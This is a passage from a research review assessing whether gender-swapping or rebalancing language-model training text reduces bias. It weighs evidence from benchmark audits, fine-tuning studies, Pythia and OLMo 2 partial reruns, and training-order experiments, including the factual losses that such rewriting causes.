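These samples are small. With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and with 19 it has to exceed about 0.46. The models in Kaneko and colleagues' sample are also related, because each treated model shares most of its training with an untreated one. Such studies can rule out a very close relationship between the measures but could easily miss a moderate one.

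Noise in the tests lowers correlations further. If a measure's reliability is the correlation between its scores on two equivalent versions of the test, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Measurement noise can make a correlation look weaker than it is. If each measure has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4. Bias scores vary considerably between random seeds, and some categories contain few items, so noise probably explains part of the disagreement. But a test too noisy to correlate with anything is also too noisy to show that a treatment worked.

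Low correlations between the two measures across models are a reason to distrust intrinsic scores as evidence, but they do not show that perturbed pretraining fails. RoBERTa and GPT-2 differ in size, design and training text, all of which can affect one measure and not the other. Swapping genders in the training text could still lower both measures in each model, even if the ranking of models on one measure does not predict their ranking on the other. The fine-tuning results of Tokpo, Kaneko and their respective colleagues are more direct evidence on whether treatment works, because they compare models treated to reduce bias with untreated ones on the task.

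### Faults in the tests

Some sentences in bias tests don't measure what they should. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined what StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender are each meant to measure and whether their sentences measure it. They found that the tests often don't define what they measure and rely on unstated assumptions about what makes a sentence a stereotype. The paper lists 22 types of fault, from confused concepts to basic errors in constructing the sentence pairs.

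Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, used that inventory to go through the gender items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs one by one. These are some of the faults they found:

| Test | Item | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | "The young/old grandfather spoiled his grandchildren" | The contrast is about age, not gender |
| CrowS-Pairs | "House burglars/Women have likely murdered people" | Burglars are not a gender, and the intended stereotype is unclear |
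| StereoSet | "The schoolboy is athletic/religious" | Nearly repeats other items |

In other items, the two versions differ in an adjective instead of a person's gender. For example, "Her mother was very nurturing/masculine" compares the probabilities of two adjectives, but "masculine" is an odd word to use about anyone's mother. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar rewrote such items to change only the gender, as in "Her mother/father was very nurturing". They deleted items they could not repair, leaving 410 of the original 462. One expert made the edits, and two other annotators checked a sample.

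They then scored about 20 versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which are both supposed to measure gender stereotypes. With the original items, the correlation between the two tests was only 0.33, which was not significant. With the repaired items, it was 0.45.

Most of the remaining disagreement between CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet seems to come from their subject matter. In the repaired CrowS-Pairs, 53.5% of items concern roles and behaviour, such as who washes the dishes, compared with 22.0% in StereoSet, which has more about attitudes and beliefs. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar gave each type of stereotype equal weight, the correlation rose to 0.67. So if a treatment weakens stereotypes about character but not those about housework, the two tests will disagree without either being wrong.

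Their sample included five models trained on gender-swapped text, two of them from scratch. These are the scores before weighting, with 50 as neutral:

| Model and treatment | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Large, pretrained on swapped text | 57.6 → 57.6 | 65.0 → 62.2 |
| ALBERT Large, pretrained on swapped text | 50.3 → 56.0 | 62.2 → 56.6 |
| BERT Large, further training | 57.6 → 54.4 | 65.0 → 62.2 |
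| BERT Base, further training | 56.0 → 49.5 | 62.2 → 61.5 |
| RoBERTa Base, further training | 60.3 → 48.9 | 69.2 → 54.6 |

Eight of the ten scores moved closer to 50, which modestly supports the claim that swapping reduces bias. But after pretraining on swapped text, ALBERT scored as more biased on CrowS-Pairs and less biased on StereoSet. Weighting the types of stereotype equally did not remove this conflict. Each test has only about 200 gender items, so some of these changes could be chance.

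SEAT results can depend on the choice of sentence template, even though the templates are supposed to add no meaning. Delobelle and colleagues measured bias for random sets of professions and found that results from different templates often correlated weakly. The correlation was slightly negative between "There is the ..." and "The ... is there", which contain the same words. Results were more stable when the researchers used the vector of the inserted word instead of the vector of the whole sentence. This sensitivity to templates weakens one of the stronger results in FairBERTa's favour, since its clearest improvement at 160GB was on WEAT and SEAT.

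CrowS-Pairs contains faulty tests, so FairBERTa's improvements on it are less convincing, and so are its worse scores on race and age.

### Models that follow prompts

All the fine-tuning studies above used masked models. Many people now use autoregressive models by prompting them, which leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model no new training data from which to relearn a stereotype. One would therefore expect more of the bias from pretraining to carry over. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* supports this expectation. Unlike the earlier work on fine-tuning, it finds that the intrinsic gender biases of pretrained models, including Mistral and Falcon, do carry over to prompting.

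If so, there is more reason to perturb pretraining text for prompted models than for fine-tuned ones. Prompted models would also keep any bias that perturbation fails to remove or introduces by overcorrecting.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to associate a group with high or low status does not reliably predict whether its decisions are biased. A prompted model might therefore keep an association from pretraining without it affecting a particular decision.

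Chatbots also go through instruction training between pretraining and use, which could weaken stereotypes, restore them or teach the model not to express them. None of these studies gave the same instruction training to models pretrained on original and perturbed text and then compared them, so they don't show whether perturbed pretraining would make a chatbot's responses less biased.

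## What perturbation removes besides stereotypes, the debate since 2022

Perturbation weakens every association with a group, including those that are true or useful. Changing text so that men and women appear equally often next to "shopping" also makes them appear more equally next to "gave birth". Qian and colleagues acknowledged that no associations would be "spared". They thought that judging which ones are harmful is often subjective, so they began by weakening them all.

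GLUE can hardly detect this cost, because the sentences in its tasks supply most of what a model needs to answer.

### Changed facts in the rewritten text

In the expert audit of PANDA's human rewrites, the most common problem was a changed fact. Two experts checked each snippet, and at least one of them marked a changed fact in 44.7% of cases. Their 74% agreement implies that both did so in 18.7%. By either count, changed facts were more common than mistakes in the rewriting itself.

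In one passage, Queen Victoria had to live with her mother because social convention required it of an unmarried young woman. The perturber changed her to King Victor, who never existed, applied the same convention to an unmarried young man, and kept Albert as the monarch's future husband. In a news item about the Senate confirming Janet Yellen as head of the Federal Reserve, it changed her name to John.

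The 44.7% figure probably overstates the problem for pretraining text, because the program that selected PANDA's snippets favoured text with many named entities. A rewrite is most likely to falsify facts about real people, while changing the gender of a character in a novel introduces no factual error.

The damage also depends on whether the name changes. If Victoria becomes Victor throughout a passage, the model trains on text about an invented king and on less text about the real queen. If the name stays and only the pronouns change, the passage contradicts other passages about the same person. In FairBERTa's training data, the rewritten passages replaced the originals, so the model could learn the true version only from other passages.

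Qian and colleagues deleted 43 offensive rewrites from PANDA, including ones with phrases such as "cherokee supremacy", changed from "white supremacy". An automatic toxicity classifier did not help find them because it mostly flagged text with explicit themes, including an acceptable rewrite about someone with a bloody face. The researchers instead checked the changed phrases by hand, which would be impossible for 160GB of text.

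### Lost knowledge about groups

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, measured this kind of loss in models further trained on swapped text. They had GPT-4 write commonsense statements about groups, such as "My mom gives birth to me", which debiasing should not affect, and checked the statements by hand. Their retention score is the percentage of these statements on which the treated model makes the same prediction as the original.

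| Treatment | BERT, gender | BERT, race | GPT-2, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 75.0 | 79.2 | 67.9 |
| Unswapped text, more dropout | 87.5 | 93.8 | 71.0 |
| FAST, an edit aimed at individual stereotypes | 95.8 | 89.6 | 82.1 |

BERT's predictions changed on a quarter of the gender statements after CDA, while its language modelling score on StereoSet fell by only about one point. The bias scores of the CDA and dropout models match those in the survey by Meade and colleagues, so the models are probably the same. If so, the dropout results are a rough control for the further training, and by that comparison swapping caused about half of BERT's loss on gender, most of its loss on race, and almost none of GPT-2's loss.

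The evidence is thin, however. The percentages are consistent with only 48 statements for BERT and 28 for GPT-2, in which case swapped and unswapped training would differ by six or seven statements for BERT and one for GPT-2. The score also measures agreement with the original model rather than truth, so a corrected mistake would count as a loss.

Chen and colleagues also report a GLUE average of 62.8 for BERT after CDA, compared with 77.5 in the earlier survey. Their CDA and dropout models have identical scores on four tasks, including 2.07 on CoLA. This suggests that the fine-tuning failed, not that the models had lost that much ability.

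### Why hate speech is not symmetric

Some tasks require a model to know how people treat different groups. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gives the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People on internet forums often use "gay", but not "straight", as an insult, so a good toxicity classifier should score the two remarks differently. A classifier that must score them alike will either miss the insult or flag the harmless remark.

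Stereotypes create a similar asymmetry. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that assuming a Muslim is a terrorist is more harmful than assuming the same of an atheist, because only the first assumption repeats a stereotype. They also point out that a model has to know that people associate women with shopping to recognise this as a stereotype.

Pretraining text has no labels that perturbation could make wrong, but perturbation still removes useful information. A model pretrained on the same insults about every group learns less about which groups people actually insult, and has to learn this from the moderation data instead.

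Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested a related kind of training data. They trained sexism and hate speech classifiers partly on posts that people had edited slightly to reverse the correct label, for example from sexist to non-sexist. These edited posts made up about half of the training data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. The two test sets were posts from other sources that contain gendered or identity words, and HateCheck, a collection of difficult cases written to test hate speech classifiers.

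Each cell shows the result without the edited posts, then with them. False alarms are the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, and misses are the share of harmful posts that it fails to flag.

| Task and test | Classifier | F1 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, identity words | BERT | 0.60 → 0.65 | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate speech, identity words | Logistic regression | 0.40 → 0.58 | 12% → 31% | 93% → 53% |
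| Sexism, identity words | BERT | 0.57 → 0.65 | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism, identity words | Logistic regression | 0.51 → 0.56 | 19% → 29% | 71% → 56% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 0.67 → 0.88 | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.52 → 0.61 | 45% → 50% | 47% → 28% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 0.49 → 0.53 | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.44 → 0.53 | 32% → 60% | 65% → 32% |

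The classifiers generalised better to new data in all eight comparisons but raised more false alarms in seven, partly because they flagged more posts of every kind. Flagging more posts also reduced misses. A stricter threshold would remove some false alarms but bring back some misses. The false alarms matter because people who disclose their identity or report abuse also use these words.

Edits to identity words tended to cause the most false alarms. Mixing different kinds of edits reduced false alarms without lowering F1.

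This result may not apply to demographic perturbation. Sen and colleagues' edits reverse the label, so a classifier can learn that an identity word is a sign of hate. Demographic perturbation changes the group and keeps the label, which should teach a classifier to disregard which group a post mentions. Sen and colleagues also added the edited posts to labelled task data, not to pretraining text.

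### Where law or fact requires a distinction

Wang and colleagues built a test for whether models recognise differences between groups when they should. They were responding to cases such as Anthropic's model Claude answering that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. The test has eight parts, four on facts and four on values, with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each.

| Part | Type | What the model has to decide |
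|---|---|---|
| Religion | Fact | Which of two countries has a larger share of Christians |
| Occupation | Fact | Which group is overrepresented in a job |
| Law | Fact | When American law allows different treatment |
| Asylum | Fact | Which religious group has the better claim to asylum |
| Assumptions | Value | Which assumption about a person is more harmful |
| Phrases | Value | Which of two phrases is more harmful |
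| Affirmative action | Value | Which group needs more representation in a job |
| Cultural appropriation | Value | Who should avoid wearing, for example, a war bonnet |

One legal question is whether a shop that bans headwear could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the two cases differ.

In each part, the groups differ in 1,000 questions and should receive the same treatment in the other 1,000. In the first set, let A be the number of answers that name the right group, B the number that name the wrong one, and C the number that say there is no difference. In the second set, D and E are the numbers of answers that wrongly name one group or the other. The two scores are

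DiffAware = A ÷ (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A ÷ (A + D + E)

A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0 on DiffAware. One that always names a group, and names the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on existing fairness tests, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. Prompts that told a model to be unbiased lowered its DiffAware score in every case except asylum. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation switched to "neither" after such a prompt.

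Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. They attribute this partly to convenience, since it is easy to change the group in a text and check whether the output changes. The fairscore works this way, so it cannot distinguish a model that has lost a stereotype from one that has lost a relevant fact.

The new scores also have problems. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that across 22 versions of the prompt, Gemma 2 9B's DiffAware score ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 on affirmative action, but only from 0.22 to 0.34 on law. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out the four factual parts because a wrong answer may show only that the model lacks the knowledge. This is less of a drawback when evaluating perturbed pretraining, because lost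 knowledge is one of the possible harms being studied.

Wang and colleagues did not test perturbed pretraining. Testing it would require giving the same questions to models pretrained on original text and models pretrained on perturbed text, then scoring questions that require a distinction separately from those that require equal treatment. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scores them separately for a different training method, with 1,121 questions of the first kind and 698 of the second.

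### Less awareness of race, more implicit bias

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a case in which ignoring race seems to make bias worse. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. In explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to match "black" and "white" with such terms itself.

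Alignment reduced biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised biased answers to the implicit prompts from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random matching would give 50% on the implicit prompts.

The researchers then examined the smaller Llama 3 8B. In the implicit prompts, the aligned version represented "black" and "white" mainly as colours, while the unaligned version represented them about equally as colours and races. The researchers suggest that when a model does not represent the words as races, it also does not activate what it learned about avoiding racism. To test this, they replaced the model's internal representations of the two words with ones from a text about race, and implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat the words as races lowered implicit bias to 42.4% and also reduced bias on explicit prompts.

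The 91.4% may not measure racial bias, because the model could be matching colours and repeating the old symbolism of black as bad and white as good. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, and a reader who rejects that definition will find the result less worrying. The study also covers only one family of models and one pair of ambiguous words.

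They did not test perturbed pretraining either, and their proposed mechanism may not apply to it. In their account, alignment leaves the association with "black" in place and hides the word's racial meaning, which would have prompted caution, whereas perturbation is supposed to weaken the association. FairBERTa also had no alignment training, so it had no learned caution to bypass.

### Can a text change someone's sex and nothing else?

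Demographic perturbation assumes that a writer can change a person's gender or race in a text without changing anything else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject a similar assumption in causal models of discrimination. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes this kind of causal approach, defining a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group.

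Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments women did about as well as men or slightly better. Women applied more often to departments with more applicants per place. A causal model treats sex, choice of department and admission as separate variables connected by arrows. To look for direct discrimination, an analyst changes the applicant's sex in the model and holds the department fixed. This assumes modularity, meaning that one link can change while the others stay the same.

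They argue that sex does not meet this condition, because men applying to study mathematics more often than women is part of what sex means in society, not a separate effect of it. They compare this to Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection, which are part of what Catholicism is. If all Catholics switched to Saturday services at a synagogue, a modular model would absurdly treat "Catholic" as meaning the same as before.

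They also compare sex with having attached earlobes. Rejecting an applicant because of their earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but not discrimination in the usual sense, because earlobes have no social meaning. Sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the social meaning of sex, so a model that separates sex from that meaning leaves out what makes the discrimination wrong. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes a related argument that such methods may need an incoherent theory of what race is.

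These arguments are about causal models, but rewritten text raises the same difficulty. King Victor lives under a convention for unmarried women, so he is not simply Victoria with a different sex. Someone also has to decide which words count as gendered. Some annotators asked about body parts, which stay the same when a person's gender changes. Qian and colleagues kept those examples to include transgender people.

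The objection is stronger against the fairscore than against perturbed training. The fairscore measures how a classifier reacts to names, pronouns and other explicit markers. This may differ from how the classifier treats texts by or about women, which differ from other texts in many more ways. Training on perturbed text does not require the text to describe society accurately. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves want a world in which mathematics is no longer "a male-y thing", and perturbed text can describe such a world.

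But if gender consists of many connected associations, changing the explicit markers will leave the associations among other words intact. Hall Maudslay and colleagues found this in word vectors, where a classifier could still tell which gender most words had originally leaned toward after name swapping.

### Counterfactual text, known people and targeted methods

Qian and colleagues defended counterfactual text as a research tool, arguing that researchers have no strict obligation to reproduce the world as it is and could write about a past in which the first person on the moon was non-binary. They also proposed training a model on text in which everyone belongs to one underrepresented group, such as women, to see how its internal representations change. These arguments work well for an experimental model, but less well for a model that people will ask about history.

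For tasks that depend on facts, they suggested leaving known people unchanged. An entity linking system, which matches names in a text to a database of known entities, could identify Queen Victoria so that the perturber skips her. That would protect many facts but also preserve much of the imbalance, since most gendered sentences in Wikipedia are about men. In experiments by Hall Maudslay and colleagues, leaving named people unchanged also limited the benefit of swapping.

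A third option is to weaken only harmful associations. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, tried this by editing finished Llama models. They wanted "The salesperson laughed because" to lead equally to "he" and "she", but "The king laughed because" still to lead to "he". They fitted the equation

P(he) − P(she) = a × stereotype score + b × factual score + constant

where the scores describe how strongly a word is associated with men by stereotype ("plumber") or by definition ("king"). An ideal edit would bring a to zero and leave b unchanged.

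| Model | a: original | a: untargeted edit | a: targeted edit | b: original | b: untargeted edit | b: targeted edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.098 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.159 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0.209 |

The targeted edit removed less factual information than the untargeted one, but it still removed 36% to 40% and left more of the stereotype in place. On WinoBias, the two edits reduced bias by about the same amount, which is better evidence that targeting helps. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes another method that maintained or increased a model's reliance on factual gender, whereas two untargeted methods greatly reduced it. FAST, the method by Chen and colleagues, lowered BERT's StereoSet gender score from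 60.3 to 51.2 and kept 95.8% of its predictions on the gender statements.

All three methods change a finished model instead of its training text. Parihar and colleagues offer the closest equivalent for text. Because a plain swap ignores the social context of the changed attribute, they use a larger model to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. This could make a passage about King Victor more coherent, but it does not distinguish harmful associations from useful ones. For a perturber to do that, someone would have to decide which associations are harmful and which are useful. Qian and colleagues avoided that judgement by weakening all of them.

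## Changing pronouns during the training of autoregressive models, 2023 to 2025

Most of the earlier evidence comes from masked models. The main autoregressive exceptions are Lu and colleagues' small recurrent network and public models such as GPT-2 and DialoGPT, which researchers trained further on swapped text. Pretraining a large autoregressive model twice, once on original text and once on altered text, costs more than most research groups can afford. Since 2023, some researchers have instead rerun only part of a model's pretraining.

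### How to rerun part of a training run

Researchers need more than the finished model for this. They need a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training, and the exact text that the model saw next, in the same order. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released both for 16 autoregressive models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model has 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. A rerun then works as follows:

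1. Load a checkpoint along with its optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide how far to adjust each weight.
2. Reconstruct the batches of text that followed this checkpoint in the original run.
3. Change the words under study and leave the rest alone.
4. Train to a later checkpoint and compare the result with the original model at the same point.

Both models have then trained for the same number of steps on the same documents, except for the changed words. Most of the experiments on further training lacked this control. The two models are also identical up to the checkpoint, whereas FairBERTa and RoBERTa came from separate runs.

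Repeating the same stretch of training from the same checkpoint on the same text can still give different results, so a single rerun can mislead. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) found this in *Rewriting History* and attribute it to noise from distributing the work across many GPUs. The differences can be large on selected test items. On multiple-choice questions that the original models had answered correctly, the models retrained on unchanged text got only 78% to 90% right.

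### Masculine pronouns made feminine in Pythia

Biderman and colleagues reran the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens, or about 10,000 steps) for the models with 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters, replacing masculine pronouns in the training text with feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also reran the last 21%. The 6.9B model has more than five times as many parameters as Llama-3.2-1B, the largest model in the experiments on further training.

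These models trained on a version of the Pile, a public collection of English text, with near-duplicates removed. This version has 207 billion tokens, so a run of 300 billion tokens goes through it about one and a half times. The models had therefore trained on all the text once in its original form before the pronouns changed.

The replacement changes "he" to "she" but leaves "she" as it is, so the altered text is skewed toward feminine pronouns. Suppose 90% of the pronouns for nurses and 10% of those for engineers are feminine. The table shows how different changes would affect these shares over the whole training run, assuming early and late text count equally.

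| Change to the training text | Nurses: "she" | Engineers: "she" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Masculine made feminine in the last 7% | 90.7% | 16.3% | 74.4 points |
| Masculine made feminine in the last 21% | 92.1% | 28.9% | 63.2 points |
| Masculine made feminine throughout | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Each sentence swapped on a coin toss throughout | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Making every pronoun feminine would close the gap in pronoun predictions between nurses and engineers as fully as choosing each pronoun at random, but the model would learn to expect "she" for everybody. If it gave "he" a probability of 1%, its loss would be 6.6 bits each time "he" appeared in ordinary text, compared with 1 bit for a balanced model. Changing pronouns in only the last 7% of training should have little effect, shrinking the gap by less than six percentage points.

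Biderman and colleagues used only the WinoBias sentences that fit the stereotype, and turned each into a multiple-choice question. In one, a mover greets a librarian and asks the librarian where the books are, and the model must choose "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". The score is the share of stereotypical answers, so 0.5 is neutral. The score fell at every model size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring the stereotypical answer to favouring the opposite one.

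If "her" is the stereotypical answer to half the questions, a model that always answers "her" scores exactly 0.5 on this measure, the same as a model without stereotypes. A fall towards 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that the model has unlearned anything about particular jobs.

A score below 0.5 is harder to explain this way. With equal numbers of questions about each kind of job, it means the model chose "her" more often for male-dominated jobs than for female-dominated ones. Training may have overcorrected for the male-dominated jobs because most of the changed pronouns were there. Separate scores for the two kinds of job could test this, but Biderman and colleagues report one combined score.

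On CrowS-Pairs, they measured the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigned lower perplexity to the more stereotyping sentence. They used the English gender items from a version that other researchers had revised after Blodgett and colleagues criticized the original. The reruns lowered this percentage at every model size, most clearly in the larger models, which were also more biased initially.

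Perplexity depends on every word in the sentence, including "he" and "she", which Nangia and colleagues' original score left out. A model that has just trained on text full of "she" will tend to assign higher probability to sentences with "she", whether or not they express a stereotype. This may explain some of the change on CrowS-Pairs. The scores also fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues leave open whether the bias itself was changing or the test is unreliable.

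Their explanations for the effect of model size are hard to reconcile. They suggest that larger models stereotype less on WinoBias because they learn more complex relationships between jobs and pronouns, but are more biased on CrowS-Pairs because they learn the patterns in their training text more strongly. Both explanations could be true of different stereotypes, but neither could be relied on to predict the effect of model size on a new test.

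### What happened to performance on LAMBADA

Biderman and colleagues used LAMBADA to check whether the change hurt the models. In this test, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and the passages are chosen so that it needs context from before the last sentence. Accuracy is the share of last words it gets right.

The main text of *Pythia* reports a "marginal decrease" in perplexity on LAMBADA, which would literally be an improvement. The appendix describes the same result as no "major dips in accuracy", so the main text probably means slightly worse performance. The paper presents the scores as graphs and does not define how large a dip would be major.

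LAMBADA is a reasonable check that the models can still follow a passage. But it scores only the last word, so it hardly measures the most obvious damage, a reduced ability to predict "he" in ordinary text. It is also the only performance test Biderman and colleagues discuss for the altered models, although they tested the standard Pythia models on eight benchmarks. Their result makes a collapse in performance unlikely, but does not rule out smaller losses or losses on other tasks.

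*Pythia* (2023) also mentions no repeat training runs on the altered text. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 full training runs to the Pythia suite, bringing it to ten random seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Researchers could use the new runs to measure how much the two bias scores vary without the pronoun changes, and compare that variation with the effect of the intervention.

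### Changing pronouns near particular jobs in OLMo 2

Nadkarni and colleagues replaced pronouns only in documents that mention a job about which the model had shown bias. They used two versions of OLMo 2, one with about one billion parameters and the other with seven billion. OLMo 2 is an autoregressive model whose developers have released its training data and checkpoints.

They began with 783 pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ only in the pronoun's gender and stayed closer to the original task than Biderman and colleagues did. They measured bias as accuracy on the sentences that fit the stereotype minus accuracy on those that contradict it.

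From these pairs, they selected those where the model got the stereotypical sentence right and the other one wrong. They then searched the next stretch of training text for documents containing both the job and a pronoun of the stereotypical gender. In these documents, they changed every such pronoun to the opposite gender, so "he" became "she" for jobs the model associated with men, and "she" became "he" for jobs it associated with women. They ran the two experiments separately.

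In a document about a male-dominated job, the program changed the pronouns of any man mentioned, whether or not he held the job. It used a grammatical parser to help with ambiguous forms such as "his", which became "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his".

| Bias to reduce | Model | Steps rerun | Sentence pairs selected | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
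| Towards men | 1B | 5,500–6,000 | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Towards men | 7B | 2,000–2,150 | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Towards women | 1B | 5,500–6,000 | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Towards women | 7B | 2,000–2,150 | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The accuracy gap narrowed in all four experiments, and it narrowed more in the 1B model, which was also more biased. Changing fewer than 1% of tokens for as few as 150 steps had a measurable effect.

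The sentence selection would make almost any rerun look like a success. At the checkpoint used for selection, the gap on the chosen pairs is 100 points by definition, because the model got every stereotypical sentence right and every non-stereotypical one wrong. Some of those answers were luck, so the gap will shrink in a rerun even if the training text stays the same. Nadkarni and colleagues therefore also retrained on the original text, three times for each experiment, and compared the averages. This control makes the result convincing, and Biderman and colleagues had no equivalent.

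The samples are small, though. With 18 pairs, one answer changes accuracy by 5.6 points. The results also do not cover the several hundred pairs that the researchers left out. A model could lose its bias on the selected pairs and acquire the opposite bias on others.

That risk exists because the altered documents reverse the stereotype instead of balancing it, as in Webster and colleagues' one-sided training of BERT. Here, though, training stopped after 150 or 500 steps.

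### Was there a cost in OLMo 2?

Nadkarni and colleagues report no test of general performance after the pronoun change, though a large loss seems unlikely because over 99% of tokens stayed the same. Their experiment supports the claim that altered text reduces bias, but it does not show whether task performance suffers.

The same paper contains indirect evidence about one possible drawback. In separate experiments, the researchers tested how the models learn facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They took the documents mentioning both "Paris" and "France" that the model trained on just before it learned the fact, replaced them with unrelated ones, and retrained. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell, while accuracy on the other facts hardly changed. When they replaced every document that mentioned either term, the models did not learn the targeted facts at all.

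They got similar results with exam questions. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 documents that a keyword search ranked most relevant. Accuracy on the targeted questions fell by 13 to 42 points, depending on the model and the dataset.

A perturber that changes Queen Victoria to King Victor also removes text in which a name and a fact appear together. These experiments suggest that the model would then learn less about Victoria, but that a score averaged over many facts would barely drop. The comparison is imperfect because Nadkarni and colleagues removed whole documents, while perturbation edits them. Changing only pronouns, as in their bias experiment, keeps the names and should cause less of this loss.

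### Why the order of the text matters

Both studies measured bias immediately after the models trained on the altered text. If recent text influences a model more than earlier text, their results overstate the effect of spreading the same changes evenly through training.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Rogers (2025), in *DECAF*, tested the influence of order directly. They trained Pythia's smallest design, with 14 million parameters, from scratch with five random seeds on BabyLM, a collection of about 115 million words, roughly as many as a child encounters before the age of 12. Masculine pronouns are about twice as common in it as feminine ones. They balanced the two by removing about 500,000 sentences that had only masculine pronouns, without rewriting any text.

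They then sorted the sentences by the gender of their pronouns. In one version, the models first saw sentences with feminine pronouns, then sentences with both kinds, then sentences with masculine pronouns. The other version reversed the order. Sentences without gendered pronouns appeared throughout.

All the models trained on equal numbers of masculine and feminine sentences, but their bias on WinoBias followed the order of the text. They favoured whichever gender came first, were briefly close to neutral around the midpoint, and then favoured the gender that came last until the end of training.

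Developers normally shuffle their text, so such an extreme order would not arise in practice. But the result fits the Pythia result, where changing the last 7% of the text reversed the 6.9B model's preference, although pronoun counts alone would predict only a small shift. It also raises a doubt about the OLMo 2 result, because Nadkarni and colleagues changed the text very early in pretraining and measured bias straight away. The models would normally then train on far more text with the original pronouns, which might restore the bias. The researchers did not test this, and they acknowledge that results from such short stretches of training may not apply to a fully trained model.

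Pretraining one autoregressive model from scratch on perturbed text and another on the original text would answer the question for such models. *DECAF* is the closest recent match to that experiment. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv for work since 2025 on autoregressive models pretrained from scratch on gender-swapped or demographically rebalanced text found no models trained on swapped text.

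### Do results for masked models apply to autoregressive ones?

Without that experiment, it is unclear how far FairBERTa's results apply to autoregressive models. Comparing BERT with GPT-2 is little help in answering this, because the two differ in their training text and design as well as in how they predict words. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences in *Seq vs Seq*. Their Ettin suite has a masked and an autoregressive model at each of six sizes, from 17 million to one billion parameters. Both models in a pair have the same number of layers and train on the same text, up to two trillion tokens. They differ only in which words they predict and whether they can see the words that follow.

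Weller and colleagues compared the pairs on Winogender sentences by having each model choose a masculine, feminine or neutral pronoun. The masked models filled in a blank. For the autoregressive models, the researchers took the version of the sentence with the lowest perplexity. Both kinds favoured masculine pronouns, the autoregressive models perhaps slightly more. The masked models chose neutral pronouns much more often than the autoregressive models did. Larger autoregressive models chose masculine pronouns less often than smaller ones, while the masked models showed no steady trend with size.

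Training on the same text biased both kinds of model in the same direction, but their patterns of pronoun choices differed. Some of the difference may come from the two ways of choosing a pronoun. Weller and colleagues did not try to reduce the bias in either kind, so their comparison does not directly show whether perturbation would work equally well in both.

It is more useful for finding where task performance might drop. The table gives accuracy on the original Winogender task, the entailment task MNLI, and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The ± figures are standard errors.

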